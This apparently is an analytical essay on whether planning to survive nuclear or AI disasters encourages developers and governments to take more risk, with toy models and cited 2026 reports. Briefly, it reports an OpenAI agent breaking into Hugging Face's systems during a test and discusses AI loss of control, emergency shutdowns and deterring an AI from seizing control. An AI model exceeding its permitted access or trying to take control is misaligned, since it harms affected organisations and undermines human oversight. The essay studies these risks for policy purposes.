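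The division also gives a poor estimate of what would happen if a food plan removed the fear of famine. If that fear did reduce the potential damage by 10 percent, removing it should raise the damage by about 11 percent. An elasticity of 0.01 implies a rise of only 0.9 percent when expected deaths fall by 90 percent. The paper's conclusion still holds, however. If the food prevented nine deaths in ten, the extra damage would leave deaths at about 11 percent of the original number instead of 10 percent, so the plan would lose only about 1 percent of its benefit.

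More seriously, the authors define moral hazard as a food plan making nuclear war "more likely or more intense", but their calculation covers only the size of arsenals, not the chance of war. They think leaders deciding on war in the heat of the moment would give little thought to countries that were not targets. That may be true, but a nuclear winter would also starve people in the countries that fought, so a food plan would reduce the losses a leader expected at home. The survey model also counts only wars that begin when a government wrongly believes it is under attack, so it leaves out deliberate attacks, where a leader's willingness to accept losses would matter most.

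One skeptical reply is that the history cannot support a numerical estimate. On this view, we do not know how much the fear of nuclear winter reduced arsenals, and we know even less about what governments would have done in the 1980s if they had also been preparing to feed survivors. Fear might restrain leaders in a crisis without their knowing it, for instance by strengthening the taboo against nuclear weapons. Researchers have no good way to measure such effects, so the skeptic could not imagine evidence that would remove the worry.

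The skeptic is right that 0.01 is not a measurement. It is at most a rough guess about arsenals. But if the data can't show that the effect is small, they can't show that it is large either, and it is hard to weigh a worry that no evidence could reduce against the lives a plan would probably save.

Even without knowing how much survival planning would affect the chance of war, we can calculate how large an increase would cancel its benefits. In the survey model, spending about $100 million on planning and research reduces the long-term harm from a full-scale nuclear war by an average of 30 percent. In Sandberg's model, a smaller budget reduces it by 20 percent. The plan would cancel these assumed benefits if it raised the chance of war by about 43 percent in the first case and 25 percent in the second. Research on seaweed and mushrooms seems unlikely to do that, but a smaller increase would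 still harm people in the target cities, since no food plan can protect them from the explosions.

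## Does planning to survive encourage AI developers to take risks?

Some of the disasters that people fear from AI would kill everyone, which would make a plan to feed survivors useless, but others would leave most people alive. Hackers might use AI to shut down a country's banks or power stations, and terrorists might use it to design a dangerous virus. Backup generators, food stocks, masks and new vaccines could save many lives then. Researchers call this kind of protection AI resilience, meaning a society's capacity to resist, absorb and recover from harm caused by advanced AI.

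Experts take survivable disasters seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if nothing much changed. A catastrophic outcome meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or some comparable harm, which is a threshold far short of extinction.

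Loss of control is harder to classify. The term covers situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that only the cases where regaining control is costly but possible call for a response plan. People would contain the AI by cutting off the computers, networks and power it needs, then remove the threat and rebuild. If nobody can regain control, such a plan is no use, even if some people survive.

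Survival planning cannot reassure a developer who fears only extinction, but it could tempt one who expects a disaster that most people would survive. A single decision can involve both risks. Suppose a company would gain 10 units from training a more powerful model. It estimates a 5 percent chance of a survivable disaster costing 190 units and a 0.1 percent chance of extinction, which it counts as a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 10.5, so the company holds off. If a resilience program halves the survivable loss, the expected loss falls to 5.75 and the company goes ahead. The program has then raised the chance of extinction from this model from zero to 0.1 percent, even though it had nothing to do with extinction. A company that counted extinction as a loss of 10,000 would hold off either way.

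Some resilience work might reduce the risk of extinction too. Gruetzemacher suggests giving people physical controls that can quickly shut down the energy supply, and building machines that will not act without a cryptographic key. He hopes such measures would let people survive, though with losses, in some cases where survival would otherwise be impossible. These measures are closer to prevention than to survival planning, although both kinds of work are called resilience.

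### What developers fund and rehearse

The largest program belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In March, its chair, Taylor (2026), wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programs. Part of this would go toward an earlier $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience.

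Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the resilience program. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he compares AI to fire and electricity. Fires destroyed whole cities until people developed hydrants, fire departments and building codes. Early electrical wiring killed workers and bystanders until engineers added insulation and circuit breakers. Zaremba recalls that the early OpenAI team thought a good outcome depended mainly on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend. He writes that alignment "remains critical" but is "only one part of the puzzle".

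Fire and electricity are encouraging examples partly because their disasters were local. If a city burned down, its neighbors could learn from the mistake. Zaremba admits that societies had millennia to adapt to fire and decades to adapt to electricity, but will have only years to adapt to AI.

When Zaremba wrote, the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants. Its first four areas were biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Much of this work is prevention. Researchers who test models or study alignment are trying to prevent a disaster, whereas protective equipment and medical treatments would limit deaths once an epidemic had begun. Zaremba does not break the grants down by area, but a program that pays for alignment research is a poor example of survival planning displacing prevention.

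In October, Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what might happen if the public and politicians turned on them after a catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

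According to Curi, the planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives knew that regulation could not pass at the time, but they wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a first catastrophe. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company prepares for a range of scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

Curi does not describe a case in which the decision to train or release a model depended on this planning. People who expect a disaster have good reason to plan for one, just as countries that fear attack build shelters. The planning does show that some executives continued to build AI while expecting it to cause serious harm, but competition alone could explain that.

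### Protecting the public and protecting the company

Plans for surviving a catastrophe can have very different effects on how much risk an AI company takes, depending on whom they protect. A plan to keep a hospital running during a cyberattack protects the public, and a plan for what to tell Congress afterward mainly protects the company, though it might also lead to better laws.

Suppose a company gains 1 unit from a risky release if nothing goes wrong, and cares only about its own losses. A disaster would cost the public 100 units and the company 20, through lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. The formula for a leader in a crisis, V/(V + L), gives the largest risk the company would accept:

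| Plan | Loss to the company | Loss to the public | Largest risk the company accepts | Expected public loss at that risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 100 | 4.8% | 4.8 |
| Protects the public | 15 | 50 | 6.3% | 3.1 |
| Protects the company | 10 | 100 | 9.1% | 9.1 |

The public plan leads the company to take slightly more risk, because a less harmful disaster would cause less anger, but it still lowers the public's expected loss. The company plan nearly doubles the public's expected loss, because it weakens the company's main reason for caution and saves nobody. These results depend on the invented numbers. If the public plan also cut the company's loss to 10, the public's expected loss would be about 4.5, and nearly all of the plan's benefit would disappear.

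The company plan is moral hazard in the strict sense. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also uses the term for cases where users and the wider community bear the harm while competition discourages the responsible companies from taking precautions. Insurance and liability law can shift some of the cost of that harm onto the companies or away from them.

An executive's private bunker would also be a clear case of moral hazard. Critics of private refuges reasonably fear that wealthy people who can escape a disaster will do less to prevent it. But gossip about who owns a bunker cannot confirm this, and no reliable account connects an AI executive's shelter with a decision about a model. A bunker would also be poor protection against a hostile AI that nobody could control, since its owner would have to come out eventually.

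### The case for resilience

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest argument for preparing society as well as controlling the technology. It traces harm through five steps: developers create an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, this causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Most AI safety policy concentrates on the first two steps, while adaptation, the paper's term for preparing society, concentrates on the last three.

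One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing secrets. The company could make employees' contact details harder to find, which the authors call avoidance, or train staff to recognize the emails, which they call defense. It could also plant false documents among the real ones, so that the thief learns less from what he steals. They call this remedy, and it is the closest of the three to survival planning. For an attack on critical infrastructure, their examples of remedy include spare capacity, rapid repair plans and compensation.

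They argue that controls on developers will become less effective as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, an early language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. As more people become able to build dangerous systems, governments will find it harder to supervise them all. Some developers will leave out safeguards. If a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) are public, users can often remove its safeguards cheaply.

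Kennedy defended shelters as insurance against accidents, and a similar argument applies to AI. If someone will eventually release a dangerous model whatever the leading companies do, preparing for it saves lives without encouraging anyone to take risks. The argument is weaker for the leading companies, because they decide when a new capability is first developed.

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing harm while "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse". Herman Kahn made a similar assumption when he said that 20 million dead is better than 40 million dead, and critics of survival planning dispute that assumption. Bernardi and colleagues also depart from it when they recommend adaptation because it would allow people to use AI more widely and developers to release more models openly. In other words, they expect society to use some of its added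 protection to take risks that would otherwise be unacceptable.

That tradeoff may be worthwhile. A model that knows virology can help students and doctors as well as terrorists, so a society with better defenses against disease can more safely let people use it. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi's essay for general readers, notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drunk driving more than offset the extra traffic. But road safety improved after many separate accidents, none of which could have killed a million people, as an attack with an engineered virus might.

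Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who have worked together at Princeton, go further in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. Nuclear nonproliferation works to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent obstacle for AI and think restrictions on the best models can gain a few months at most. They would rather spend the effort on finding flaws in the software that hospitals, schools and power companies use, and on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

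Their best evidence is from cybersecurity. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws far faster than a person can. Attackers could use these tools, but defenders had better access to their own systems and used the tools to find and fix flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that this was not painless, recalling a period when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

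They also write that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies". This strategy is bound to appeal to developers, because most of the burden falls on schools, hospitals and taxpayers. That does not make it wrong, but it gives developers a reason to recommend resilience in place of rules that would slow them down, even if they have no intention of taking more risks. The essay is about people misusing AI, so it has little bearing on a system that nobody can control.

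Even good resilience in rich countries would not make an incautious release safe, because people can use the model against countries that lack that resilience. If an AI-assisted attack brought down the power grid in a country with few electrical engineers, repairs could take much longer than in the United States. A new government in a poor country may also have no one to call at the AI companies when someone uses a model against it. These countries are like the foreigners in the earlier model of a crisis, who gained nothing from the leader's shelters but bore part of the risk he took. A developer who judged a release by how well California could cope would be ignoring the risk to most of the world.

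### When rivals spend safety on speed

Companies also compete, and a company that wants to be careful may fear that a less careful rival will win. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race between two rivals to deploy a powerful technology. They have states in mind but note that technology firms face similar pressures.

In each round, a rival can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the strongest version it can build. Deploying the strongest version gives a rival the best chance of winning but also the highest risk of a disaster. Waiting is safer because a rival may learn more in the meantime, and one that masters the technology completely can deploy it without risk. If there is a disaster, each side loses 1. Otherwise, the winner loses nothing and the loser loses an amount between 0 and 1, called enmity, which measures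 how much each side would hate to see the other win.

Safety research that makes the strongest version less dangerous has two effects. It reduces the risk each time someone deploys that version, but it also makes the rivals more willing to deploy it. One of the paper's illustrations sets enmity at 0.3 and gives the weaker version a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster each time. With those settings, two rivals with equal, incomplete knowledge would behave as follows, assuming that they settle on the least dangerous course that neither has a reason to abandon:

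| Chance of disaster each time a rival deploys the strongest version | What both rivals deploy | Overall chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22% | The weaker version | 8.7% |
| 20% | The strongest version | 21.0% |
| 8% | The strongest version | 8.4% |

Reducing the strongest version's risk from 22 to 20 percent more than doubles the overall chance of disaster. The version's risk has to fall to about 8 percent before the overall chance returns to its original level. Stafford and colleagues therefore warn that small safety improvements can do harm, and conclude that large ones are more likely to help.

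Safety research of this kind aims to prevent disasters. The paper does not cover survival planning, but its model can be applied to it. The rivals weigh how bad a disaster would be against how bad losing would be, so making a disaster half as bad affects their choices in the same way as making a loss twice as bad. If survival planning halved the harm from a disaster, the rivals in the example, with enmity at 0.6, would deploy the strongest version if its risk was below about 34 percent, up from 21 percent.

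Suppose the risk is 25 percent. Without a survival plan, both rivals choose the weaker version, and the overall chance of disaster is about 9 percent. With a plan that halves the harm from a disaster, both choose the strongest version, and the chance rises to about 26 percent. The expected harm goes up by half, even though each disaster is half as bad.

The plan backfires only at intermediate levels of risk. With or without it, the rivals deploy the strongest version if the risk is 15 percent and refuse if it is 40 percent. Since the plan doesn't change their decision in these cases, it halves the expected harm. The model therefore shows that survival planning is most dangerous when developers are hesitating and a modest reassurance would change their minds, not that it is dangerous in general.

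A related model of competing companies, by Trager and four colleagues, has a similar lesson. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that companies may use a safety breakthrough to build more powerful systems, until the systems are as risky as before. Once extra performance becomes too expensive to be worth pursuing, further safety improvements reduce the risk. So safety research may help most when companies are reckless, because they are already building the most powerful systems they can. In this model, a safety improvement makes matters worse overall only under restrictive assumptions, which Modeling Cooperation thinks are very unlikely to hold in practice.

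Newer work also suggests that danger can restrain a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that two firms can race forever if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high. A survival plan that made disaster seem less serious might therefore remove a reason to stop.

An experiment gives some reason to think the effect could be small. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and also responded to what their opponent had just done. Their general attitude to risk did not explain these choices by itself. If executives behave the same way, a company that has fallen behind may take the risk whether or not anyone has prepared for a disaster. But the participants were playing a game, and the experiment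 did not vary how well they were protected.

### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a broader argument against safety measures of all kinds. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not stop her from falling, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now.

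They argue that AI may be in the same position, for four reasons:

1. A serious AI failure will certainly occur.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures allow AI to become more powerful before it first fails.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, we should not make AI safer. The authors present this as a puzzle and invite readers to decide which premise to reject, although they think the conclusion is hard to avoid.

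Safety measures might instead prevent the failure altogether, but they would have to be extremely reliable. If an early failure would kill 20,000 people and a later one 2 million, measures that prevent the early failure but risk the later one are worthwhile only if the chance of the later one is below 1 percent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures can become that reliable, because they depend on fallible programmers, regulators and off switches.

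The second premise is weaker because it is based only on the first failure. An early failure helps only if people then stop or become much more careful. If they carry on, the world suffers both the early disaster and the later one. The authors recognize this problem in an example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack bigger, but we should obviously save it. They reply that the future of AI is less certain than the terrorist's plan, and that an early disaster might make a later one less likely. Yet they also call it somewhat naive to hope that one severe failure would end AI development for good. If a severe failure would not end it, a mild one probably wouldn't either.

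Survival planning is like a mat at the bottom of a cliff, which does not help the climber get higher but makes a fall less harmful. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it could protect people enough in the worst disasters, since undoing damage is usually harder than causing it. They also argue that mitigation could make the timing of failures less predictable, which increases the average damage if damage grows quickly over time. For example, if damage grows with the square of time, a failure in year 2 causes 4 units of damage, but an even chance of failure in year 1 or year 3 causes 5 on average. They do not explain why a stock of vaccines would make the timing less predictable.

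They have "no quarrel with ordinary mitigation efforts" unless these encourage faster development of more powerful AI. Their objection to most survival planning therefore depends on the claim critics of shelters made, that people who feel protected will take more risk. They suggest that AI that seems safe would attract more funding and progress faster. That is plausible, but they offer no evidence that preparing for a disaster has had this effect.

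### Have developers used resilience to justify a risk?

No AI developer is known to have trained or released a model on the grounds that society could recover from a disaster the model caused. OpenAI's model Astra is a useful case because the company judged it dangerous in 2026 while spending heavily on resilience.

In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards and would pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.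 The company planned to release Astra widely but limit its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Two days later, OpenAI committed $1 billion to helping the people who defend essential services from cyberattack. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* says the money will pay for subsidized access to its cyber models, training and technical support. The company was under pressure at the time. During a test in July, one of its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026).

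OpenAI justified releasing a dangerous model by citing its safeguards and restrictions, not the country's ability to recover. It also slowed down first because of the danger, as we would expect from a company that still feared a disaster. The timing is consistent with the $1 billion having made the release easier, but nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI would have waited longer without the program for defenders.

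OpenAI has cited resilience as a reason to give more people access to its technology. In its cybersecurity action plan, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, wrote that building resilience would require "broadening access" to technologies that can protect communities and critical systems. In May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offered a biology model to vetted developers and American government partners working on defense against disease.

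This is the closest a developer has come to the behavior critics fear, but it still falls short of it. OpenAI wants defenders to use the models to stop attacks, so it is not claiming that a successful attack would be tolerable. It also proposes to help defenders before the same abilities become widely available. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. Such a window would be a reason to delay a wide release until defenders have fixed their systems. But OpenAI earns money from wider access, which gives it a reason to decide too early that defenders are ready.

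These are public statements, and a company has good reason not to say publicly that it could tolerate a catastrophe. Private records would be better evidence, as they are for presidents. The strongest evidence would be a record of executives weakening a safeguard or bringing forward a release because they thought banks, hospitals and power companies could now withstand an attack. They would be relying on resilience efforts that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as "uneven and largely untested".

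## Does AI survival planning make governments more tolerant of danger?

Survival planning could affect whether governments regulate AI companies, how quickly they put AI into public services and industry, and when they step in if something goes wrong. A government that expects its hospitals and power grid to withstand an AI disaster may see less reason to slow development down. But it may also be quicker to shut off a dangerous system, because it could better cope with the disruption.

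### Resilience as a way to win

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that AI resilience could give a country an advantage over others. He starts from Charles Perrow's theory that some accidents are inevitable in complicated, tightly connected systems, however good their safety devices are. He expects AI agents, which act fast and sometimes unpredictably, to make such accidents a normal part of life. He considers futures in which accidents use up some or all of what countries gain from AI, and sets aside both human extinction and limitless abundance.

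In those futures, a country should care about what it has left after subtracting the costs of accidents. Jackson describes a sprint to build advanced AI, followed by a marathon in which countries collect the benefits and bear the costs. The loser of the sprint could win the marathon by handling accidents slightly better. In his example, the runner-up's accident costs are 5 percent lower.

To see how this could happen, take some invented numbers. Suppose AI brings each country 100 units a year, and the winner of the sprint loses 95 of them to accidents. With a five-year head start, the winner is 25 units ahead when the runner-up begins. The runner-up loses only 90.25 units a year to accidents, so it gains 9.75 a year while the winner gains 5, and it overtakes the winner a little over five years after starting. If the winner instead loses 102 units a year to accidents, it ends each year 2 units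 worse off, while the runner-up gains about 3.

This is partly an argument for caution. If the country in second place can still come out ahead, a government has less reason to cut corners to be first. Jackson warns that in the worst of his futures, "winning would effectively be losing". He also says that his focus on living with accidents is an argument against relying on prevention alone, not against prevention itself.

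Yet Jackson also lists ways resilience could help a country compete. The first is that it would support "national racing to increasingly advanced AI capability", as a hedge against things going wrong. This is the effect that critics of shelters feared, but Jackson treats it as an advantage. He also rejects the assumption that spending on resilience must slow technology down.

His reasoning therefore weakens the case for rushing to be first but strengthens the case for using AI widely, because each accident would do less harm. It gives a government no good reason to race toward systems that might cause extinction, since the paper leaves out that danger and backup generators would not reduce it. A minister who read only the list of advantages could easily miss this.

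A leader who measures success against rivals might also tolerate accidents that hurt those rivals more than their own country. Jackson expects the benefits of AI to go mostly to the country using it, while accidents may spread abroad. Jackson does not recommend tolerating such accidents, but a country with good protection and fragile competitors could gain ground even from accidents its own systems caused.

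There is little sign yet that governments accept more danger from AI because they have planned to survive it. Jackson reviewed the main national strategies and found that they all mention AI risks, but none treats the ability to manage them as a source of national advantage. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 aims to win through fast development and deployment, though it also includes work on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the federal response to AI incidents. China's plans call for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and the European Commission puts more emphasis on safety. The United States chose speed without claiming that it could absorb the accidents, so resilience is unlikely to explain that choice.

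### What governments have adopted

Proposals for AI resilience are well ahead of finished plans. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) call for resilience measures as AI spreads through power, water, transport and communications. They note that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They want governments and companies to start applying established methods for adopting risky technology before changes become too expensive, and they think the AI boom is strong enough to carry the extra cost.

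That is a proposal to adopt AI more carefully, not to slow research. It also overlaps with prevention, because a water company that introduces AI carefully may avoid the accident.

Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, told Parliament on October 12 that the government was taking "the first steps" toward a plan for responding when AI agents cause serious harm (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He had more to report on cybersecurity, where two pilot programs had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 government departments. He announced an urgent extension of that work. The government was also considering how a cybersecurity bill, then in the House of Lords, could cover loss of control and the reporting of near misses.

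The preparations have not made Narayan sound more relaxed about the danger. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quotes him telling developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." He did not announce a power to block a release, so this was only advice. But Britain's AI Security Institute, which is helping to write the response plan, also tests new models for danger, so the government is at least working on prevention as well as response.

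The American federal government has put less weight on rules. In September the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and has told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

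The task force has also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software vendor Emergent. If that is right, the policy could bring in more warnings, which would help prevention. But it would also reduce the regulatory consequences for a company that causes an incident, and so weaken one reason to be careful.

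A government that avoids regulation while preparing to hear about disasters fits the first effect fairly well. But Pendleton and colleagues point instead to American hostility to regulation and a widespread wish to stay ahead in technology. No American official is known to have argued that rules are unnecessary because the country could recover from an AI disaster.

California may combine prevention and response. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they would also require independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, and let the state limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The recommendations are not law, but Governor-elect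 Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Readiness to stop a dangerous system

An emergency shutdown might itself be very harmful. If an AI system had spread widely, stopping it could mean turning off networks or power that people need to survive. Officials who expected food shortages and deaths in hospitals might wait too long or refuse to act.

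Gruetzemacher argues that survival planning could reduce this reluctance. If a country has secure supplies of food and medicine and backup sources of power, its leaders will expect a shutdown to do less damage, so they will be more likely to authorize one when it is necessary. He wants to minimize the harm from acting so that the benefits of acting clearly outweigh the risk of doing nothing. The argument applies only when a person has to order the shutdown, because an automatic cutoff doesn't depend on a leader's willingness to act.

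Critics of civil defense feared this mechanism, which the Federation of American Scientists described as a lower provocation threshold. Gruetzemacher hopes resilience will lower a threshold in the same way. He also thinks it could deter an AI system from trying to take control, because the system would have more reason to believe that people would carry out a shutdown. Herman Kahn made the same argument about using shelters to deter the Soviet Union.

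The bold act in Gruetzemacher's case is meant to stop a disaster, while in the nuclear case it could start one, so a person could consistently oppose shelters and support stockpiles for an AI shutdown. But leaders often see their own bold acts as protective, as Kennedy could have seen an invasion of Cuba.

In Cuba, though, Soviet forces could have fired back, while a government that shuts down an AI system on its own territory usually faces no such opponent. But if the system also runs abroad, Gruetzemacher says that no country could manage a major incident without either getting other countries to cooperate or violating their sovereignty. A government that felt well protected might be too willing to violate it.

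### Would officials really act sooner?

An official who compares the cost of a shutdown with the cost of the disaster it would prevent should order it when the chance of disaster is greater than the first cost divided by the second. Suppose the shutdown costs 20 units and the disaster 100. The official then acts when the chance of disaster is above 20 percent. Preparations can change both costs:

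| Preparations | Cost of shutdown | Cost of disaster | Official acts when the chance of disaster is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Help only in a shutdown | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Help in both, but more in a shutdown | 10 | 80 | 12.5% |
| Help equally in both | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Help in both, but more in the disaster | 15 | 50 | 30% |

Gruetzemacher's argument depends on the second and third rows. But the food and generators that help people through a shutdown would also help them through an AI attack on the power grid. If they help equally in both, the official is no more ready to act than before, and he waits longer if they help more in the attack.

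The argument works best for disasters that nobody could survive or reverse, because stockpiles would reduce the harm from a shutdown but not from such a disaster. Gruetzemacher is most concerned about these dangers. An official who mainly fears blackouts and computer crime may think more like the official in the last two rows.

Officials who are readier to act would also make more mistakes. In the second row, an official who acts on a warning with an 11 percent chance of being right will usually shut down a system that would have done no harm. This can still be sensible, just as it is sensible to evacuate a building for most fire alarms. But suppose the shutdown also does 10 units of harm to other countries because they have no stockpiles, while the disaster would have affected only the official's own country. Counting the harm to all countries, the shutdown is worthwhile only if the warning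 has more than a 20 percent chance of being right, so an official who acts at 11 percent does more harm than good.

Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework, so he does not say how officials would recognize a real incident. Current proposals have the same weakness. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* discusses three proposals from California and Congress, none of which had become law when the piece appeared in late November. It argues that risk managers need to know what evidence would trigger a shutdown, who could order it and whether anyone has tested the procedure.

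The source of the evidence matters too. The Associated Press learned that the White House had asked officials at the federal center for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report to it informally, which raised concerns about the center's independence, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Political pressure on the people who assess a danger could make a shutdown too likely or not likely enough, depending on what the president wants, and storing food would not correct that.

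Gruetzemacher reasons about what leaders would do but gives no example of good supplies persuading an official to order a shutdown, or of poor supplies preventing one. Researchers might learn from electricity companies that cut power on windy days to keep their lines from starting wildfires. If these companies act sooner where homes and hospitals have backup power, that would support his argument, although the stakes are much smaller than in an AI emergency.

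Even if he is right, being ready to stop a system may make a government more willing to allow it. Suppose a new system would bring a country 1.5 units of benefit, with a 10 percent chance that the government has to shut it down. If a shutdown would cause a loss of 20 units, the expected loss is 2 and a careful government refuses the system. If stockpiles cut the loss to 10, the expected loss is 1 and the government approves it. Survival planning can therefore make the same government more willing to approve a system and, once it is running, more willing to shut it down.

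That would be a good outcome if shutdowns always worked. Suppose instead that one shutdown in a hundred fails, and that a failure costs 1,000 units. This adds 1 unit to the expected cost, raising it back to 2, so the government should refuse the system even with the stockpiles. A government that trusted its shutdown plan completely would approve the system anyway.

### Does the easier policy displace the harder one?

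Gruetzemacher recommends resilience partly because it is "politically tractable and immediately actionable", while slowing AI development is contentious and alignment remains technically uncertain. This political advantage may lead governments to choose resilience over prevention. After a serious incident, voters want their representatives to act. Legislators can pay for generators, which almost nobody opposes, or restrict AI companies, which will fight back. If they choose the generators, the pressure for restrictions may fade, even if nobody in government has come to think a disaster would be tolerable.

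Whether this does harm depends on how likely the restrictions were to pass. Suppose a law would cut the expected harm from AI by half but has a 20 percent chance of passing. On average, it reduces the harm by 10 percent. A resilience program that is certain to pass and reduces the harm by 15 percent would be worth having even if it kept the law from passing. If the law had a 40 percent chance, it would reduce the harm by 20 percent on average, and giving it up for the program would be a mistake. People who think regulation is hopeless therefore have good reason to favor resilience, but they may underestimate regulation's chances.

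The record so far shows little sign that survival planning has displaced prevention. Federal reluctance to regulate AI has other explanations, and Britain is working on testing and response together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats the capacity to prevent a catastrophe and the capacity to recover from one separately, but notes that the same institutions may support both. Britain's AI Security Institute has just over 100 technical specialists. Any time they spend on response plans takes away from testing models, though what they learn from one task should help with the other.

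Resilience is also probably hard to achieve. Stockpiles may face little opposition, but they have few advocates. Reagan's civil defense program struggled to get money and local cooperation, while the superpowers managed to sign arms control agreements. Gruetzemacher himself writes that no government has acted on research into feeding people after a global catastrophe.

An unfunded response plan will not take much money from prevention. But a minister could still offer one instead of preventive restrictions, because announcing a plan requires very little spending. The public would then have no restrictions and little protection.

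### How the nuclear and AI cases differ

Evidence about presidents and shelters applies only loosely to AI, because the decisions are different in several ways:

| | Nuclear crisis | Advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides? | A leader and a few advisers, often within days | Companies, agencies and legislatures, mostly over years |
| Who bears the loss? | Both countries' citizens, and people abroad | Mainly the public, at home and abroad |
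| Does an opponent react to the protection? | He may back down, build more weapons or strike first | Rivals have little reason to fear it, but may copy it |
| Do leaders seek the danger for gain? | Yes, in brinkmanship | No, but they seek the speed and wide use that cause it |

Any effect of survival planning on a government's tolerance of danger is harder to find with AI than with nuclear war. A single tape records Kennedy asking about evacuating cities before an invasion of Cuba. A government's tolerance of AI risk may instead be spread across many decisions, such as delaying a bill, giving inspectors a small budget and repeatedly buying AI software, none of which needs to look reckless on its own.

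AI also separates those who take the risk from those who pay for protection. In a nuclear crisis, the president could do both, whereas an AI company may take the risk and earn the profit while taxpayers pay for the backup generators. This is moral hazard in the strict sense, and a government concerned only with emergency planning may not notice that it is subsidizing the risk.

Rivals' reactions are less of a problem. American analysts feared that Soviet shelters were a preparation for war, but a food warehouse in Ohio gives China little reason to expect an attack. If Jackson persuades governments that resilience is a competitive advantage, a rival might build its own, which would protect more people. But if a government announced that it was building resilience so that it could race faster, its rivals might speed up too.

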